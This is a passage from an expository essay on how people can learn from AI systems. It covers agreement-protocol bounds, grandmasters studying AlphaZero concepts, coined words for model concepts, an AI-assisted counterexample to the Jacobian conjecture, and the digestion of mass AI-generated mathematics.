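An AI and a person can also agree without sharing most of what they know. Suppose a payment is fraudulent if exactly one of two records has been altered, and each record independently has a 50% chance of having been altered. The AI knows whether one record was altered, and an accountant knows whether the other was. Both put the chance of fraud at 50%, so they agree immediately and have no reason to keep talking, although together they know the answer. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication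 Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that the value of merely reaching agreement falls exponentially with the amount of communication a problem requires.

Even when the agreed number is right, it may not help with the next case. If a doctor comes to agree with an AI that a patient has an 80% chance of needing surgery, the doctor has learned something about that patient, but will have to ask the AI again about the next one.

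### The cost of agreeing about many things

Aaronson's result covers a single question. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, first posted in 2025, extends it to M tasks and N parties, some human and some AI, who need not share a prior. Each task has up to D possible states, and ν measures how far apart the priors are, with 0 meaning that they are the same. Apart from constant factors, the bounds are:

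| What the bound covers | Cost of agreement |
|---|---|
| Any method, at least | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Methods that first build a common prior in a particular way, in small steps, at least | MN² [Dν + log(1/ε)] bits |
| Nayebi's own method, at most | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

The first bound is low for one person and one AI. Agreeing to within 0.01 on a thousand tasks would take at least about 27,000 bits, or about 11 minutes of speech. The number of states is a bigger problem. A situation described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, and with ν at 0.1, the second bound for a single task is over 400 million bits, or four months of nonstop speech.

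That result depends heavily on its assumptions. Nayebi proves the term with D only for one class of methods, and it disappears if the parties share a prior. An AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing may begin fairly close to its user's prior on many subjects. The bounds also describe worst cases, where settling one task does not help settle the next. Real preferences overlap more, so a customer who objects to a hidden charge on a hotel bill would probably object to one in a phone contract too.

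Nayebi gives an example in which two parties with limited computing power have a common prior and one task, and only need to agree to within 0.5 half the time. The guaranteed upper limit on the number of steps is a number with about 19 trillion digits. That limit applies to one method, which has to imitate perfect reasoners closely, and doesn't measure how hard it is to agree. As Aaronson points out, two parties who ignored their evidence and both said "one half" would agree at once. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) offers another approach, which needs neither a common prior nor unlimited computation, according to Nayebi's comparison.

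Nayebi's result on rare events seems more relevant to safety. If two parties' beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-million event, a method that relies on random samples needs around a million of them to detect the difference. Nayebi concludes that people should try to agree with AI systems on a short list of objectives and focus on situations where a mistake would be dangerous, instead of trying to cover everything evenly.

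### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn an AI's reasons, which none of these theorems addresses. They used AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They searched it for ideas that people didn't have, then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

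The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose with worse sequences it had considered. They then looked for a pattern in the network's activations that involved as few activations as possible and was stronger at every step of the chosen sequence than in the rejected ones. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

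Most candidate concepts were no use for teaching. Schut and colleagues tested each one on an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and removed 27.1% of those that were left. Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both tests. This figure doesn't estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the student was another network and the researchers chose the threshold.

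Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new ones.

| Player | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

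In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. The player called this "clever". On puzzles about this concept, the player went from solving none of four to solving two of four.

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it, which is a bigger gain than luck would usually produce if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, and they had no comparison group that skipped the lesson. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up material, rather than particular concepts. But the scoring may have been too strict,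 because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

One lesson clearly failed, because a player who had found AlphaZero's move in a position about gaining space at the expense of material missed its move in a later position of the same kind. Some of AlphaZero's strength also can't be taught. It calculates enough to defend a complicated position, where a person with limited time may sensibly choose a safer move. Four of the best players alive learned this much from a small, carefully selected sample, so an average club player would probably learn less.

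### New words for new ideas

The grandmasters had to learn from examples because nobody had names for the concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models need new shared words. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because words such as "fork" and "pin" save them from describing each tactic in full.

Their method adds a made-up word to a language model. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, and the researchers adjust only the new word's numbers until a request such as "give me a ___ answer" produces the kind of reply they want. In one test, a model asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 nearly always chose 5 or 7, and a new word for "varied" made its guesses much more diverse.

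That experiment taught the model a human idea, while another used a word for whatever the model itself considered a good answer. When the researchers asked for an answer that was extremely "not good" in this sense, the model refused to give a tiramisu recipe, which fits the low scores it gave its own refusals. This is a small finding about one model, but it is an example of what such a word could reveal.

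Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that new words are useful even if a long description can express the same thing, because short words combine in ways that long descriptions don't, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also expect models to think less like people once models surpass them, since people have no concepts for things they can't yet do. They therefore reject the objection that models will come to think more like people as they improve. They accept that people can have a name for a concept without understanding it.

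That concession deserves more weight than they give it, because a word is much more useful to somebody who has half grasped an idea than to somebody who hasn't.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, had a model explain its new words. Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour on average. Replacing each word with the model's own description of it still produced 83%. But some explanations worked only on models. Asked for synonyms of a word that meant "in a single sentence", the model gave "lack". Requests for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 43 sentences to 16 and also shortened another model's replies, though English speakers wouldn't read "lack" as a request for brevity. The researchers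 had chosen all seven concepts, so the study doesn't show that a model can teach people a new one.

### Digesting a counterexample

A better example of people learning something new from an AI comes from mathematics. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

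The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches small volumes around a point. If it is never zero, two points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that, in this case, no two points do, however far apart they are. The counterexample is

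F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm by hand that the three points go to the same place, but this doesn't explain where the formula came from. The formula looks like an extraordinary coincidence, because 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, while each of the three expressions has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

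The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Others had already explained the example geometrically, but Tao wanted a version with fewer unexplained coincidences and less specialised tools. His main step was to divide the problem into three goals. The map must never send nearby points to the same place, must send some distant points to the same place, and must start from ordinary three-dimensional space.

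Multiplying polynomials achieves the first two. Three different pairs of a linear and a quadratic factor have the product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of the three roots can go into the linear factor. But nearby pairs can't give the same product if the linear factor's root differs from the other two and a further condition rules out trivial changes, such as doubling one factor and halving the other. A small change to the factors moves the roots only slightly, so it can't swap the linear factor's root for one of the others.

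The third goal was harder. The pairs of factors form a four-dimensional shape, and Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and one of them is ordinary space in unfamiliar coordinates. Tao proves this by calculation but admits he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it, so it is the one part of the miracle still unexplained. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They could explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

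This was close to an ideal case. The counterexample fits on a few lines, the idea behind it uses polynomials like those taught in school, and one of the world's leading mathematicians chose to work on it, using an AI chatbot to discuss it and check some of the calculations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 is 17 million lines of code and has no such easy starting point.

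### Results that arrive faster than people can absorb them

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this "industrial pollution". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise, generalise and use it. That process requires human attention, which is scarce, and DeMillo and Lipton argue that posting a result does not submit it to the process.

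If each manuscript took a specialist a week to read, one specialist would need about 14 years to read all 722, while 722 specialists could read them in a week. People could therefore manage one release of this size in principle, although the right specialists may not be available. Keeping up with a similar release every month would be much harder.

Some mathematicians learned from the results almost immediately. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes recognising a favourite technique in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer was "stunned" and called the solutions deeply creative. Sauer's reaction is hard to reconcile with DeMillo and Lipton's description of the collection as dead artifacts. It also suggests that people absorb an AI's result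 fastest when it rests on an idea they already know.

When people solve a problem, they usually also record what was difficult, cite the work they relied on and learn from failed attempts. In a talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao warned that AI may produce solutions without these by-products, which nobody had thought to ask for because they had always come with the solution.

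Several mathematicians have concluded that understanding should become the main aim of their work. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, opposes the use of language models but also wants mathematicians to receive credit for advancing understanding. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes Daniel Litt's imaginary library of every possible proof, where visitors could read any proof but would have nothing new to prove. Litt, who is more optimistic, thinks mathematicians would be delighted and would start working to understand what it contained.

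AI can help with that work too. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, reports using language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics as well as prove things. If models become much better at explaining, digestion could speed up along with discovery. But a reader still has to think an explanation through, and people who let the AI do that thinking may learn little, as the studies of programmers suggest.

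### Short explanations and masses of small clues

The Jacobian counterexample was easy to learn from because a short idea accounts for most of it. Other knowledge may have no short explanation. For example, a model might predict whether a patient will return to hospital from 1,000 independent clues, each of which is right only 52% of the time. A majority vote of all 1,000 is right about 90% of the time, but a majority vote of any ten is right only about 55% of the time. Even if the model honestly listed its ten best reasons, a doctor who memorised them would predict only slightly better than chance.

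Any short explanation of such a prediction leaves out most of what makes it accurate. An explanation that cites a patient's age and blood pressure as reasons they are likely to return may be true and still give the doctor a false picture of how the prediction works. The image models that identified patients' race from heavily filtered X-rays may have knowledge of this kind. Or there may be a simple idea behind it that nobody has found. The counterexample looked like 1,329 coincidences until people found a better way to describe it.

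How people should use an AI's advice depends on whether the knowledge behind it can be compressed into a short explanation. When it can, it is worth asking for the explanation and testing it on new cases. An engineer who learns that a certain alloy cracks below −20°C can use the rule without the AI, and can notice when a part is made of something else. When the knowledge can't be compressed this way, a doctor is better off treating the model as an instrument, much as people use a thermometer without understanding how it works, and judging it by its record with similar patients at the same hospital.

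That approach needs a record of similar decisions, and the most important decisions often don't have one. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty can't look up how an AI's advice turned out on many similar treaties. If the AI's reasons also can't be shortened enough for people to follow, the government can't judge the advice by its argument either. It can still ask for a plan that would do reasonably well even if the advice were wrong, or choose steps that it can reverse. Nobody has measured how much of what AI systems know can be neither explained to people nor checked against a record.
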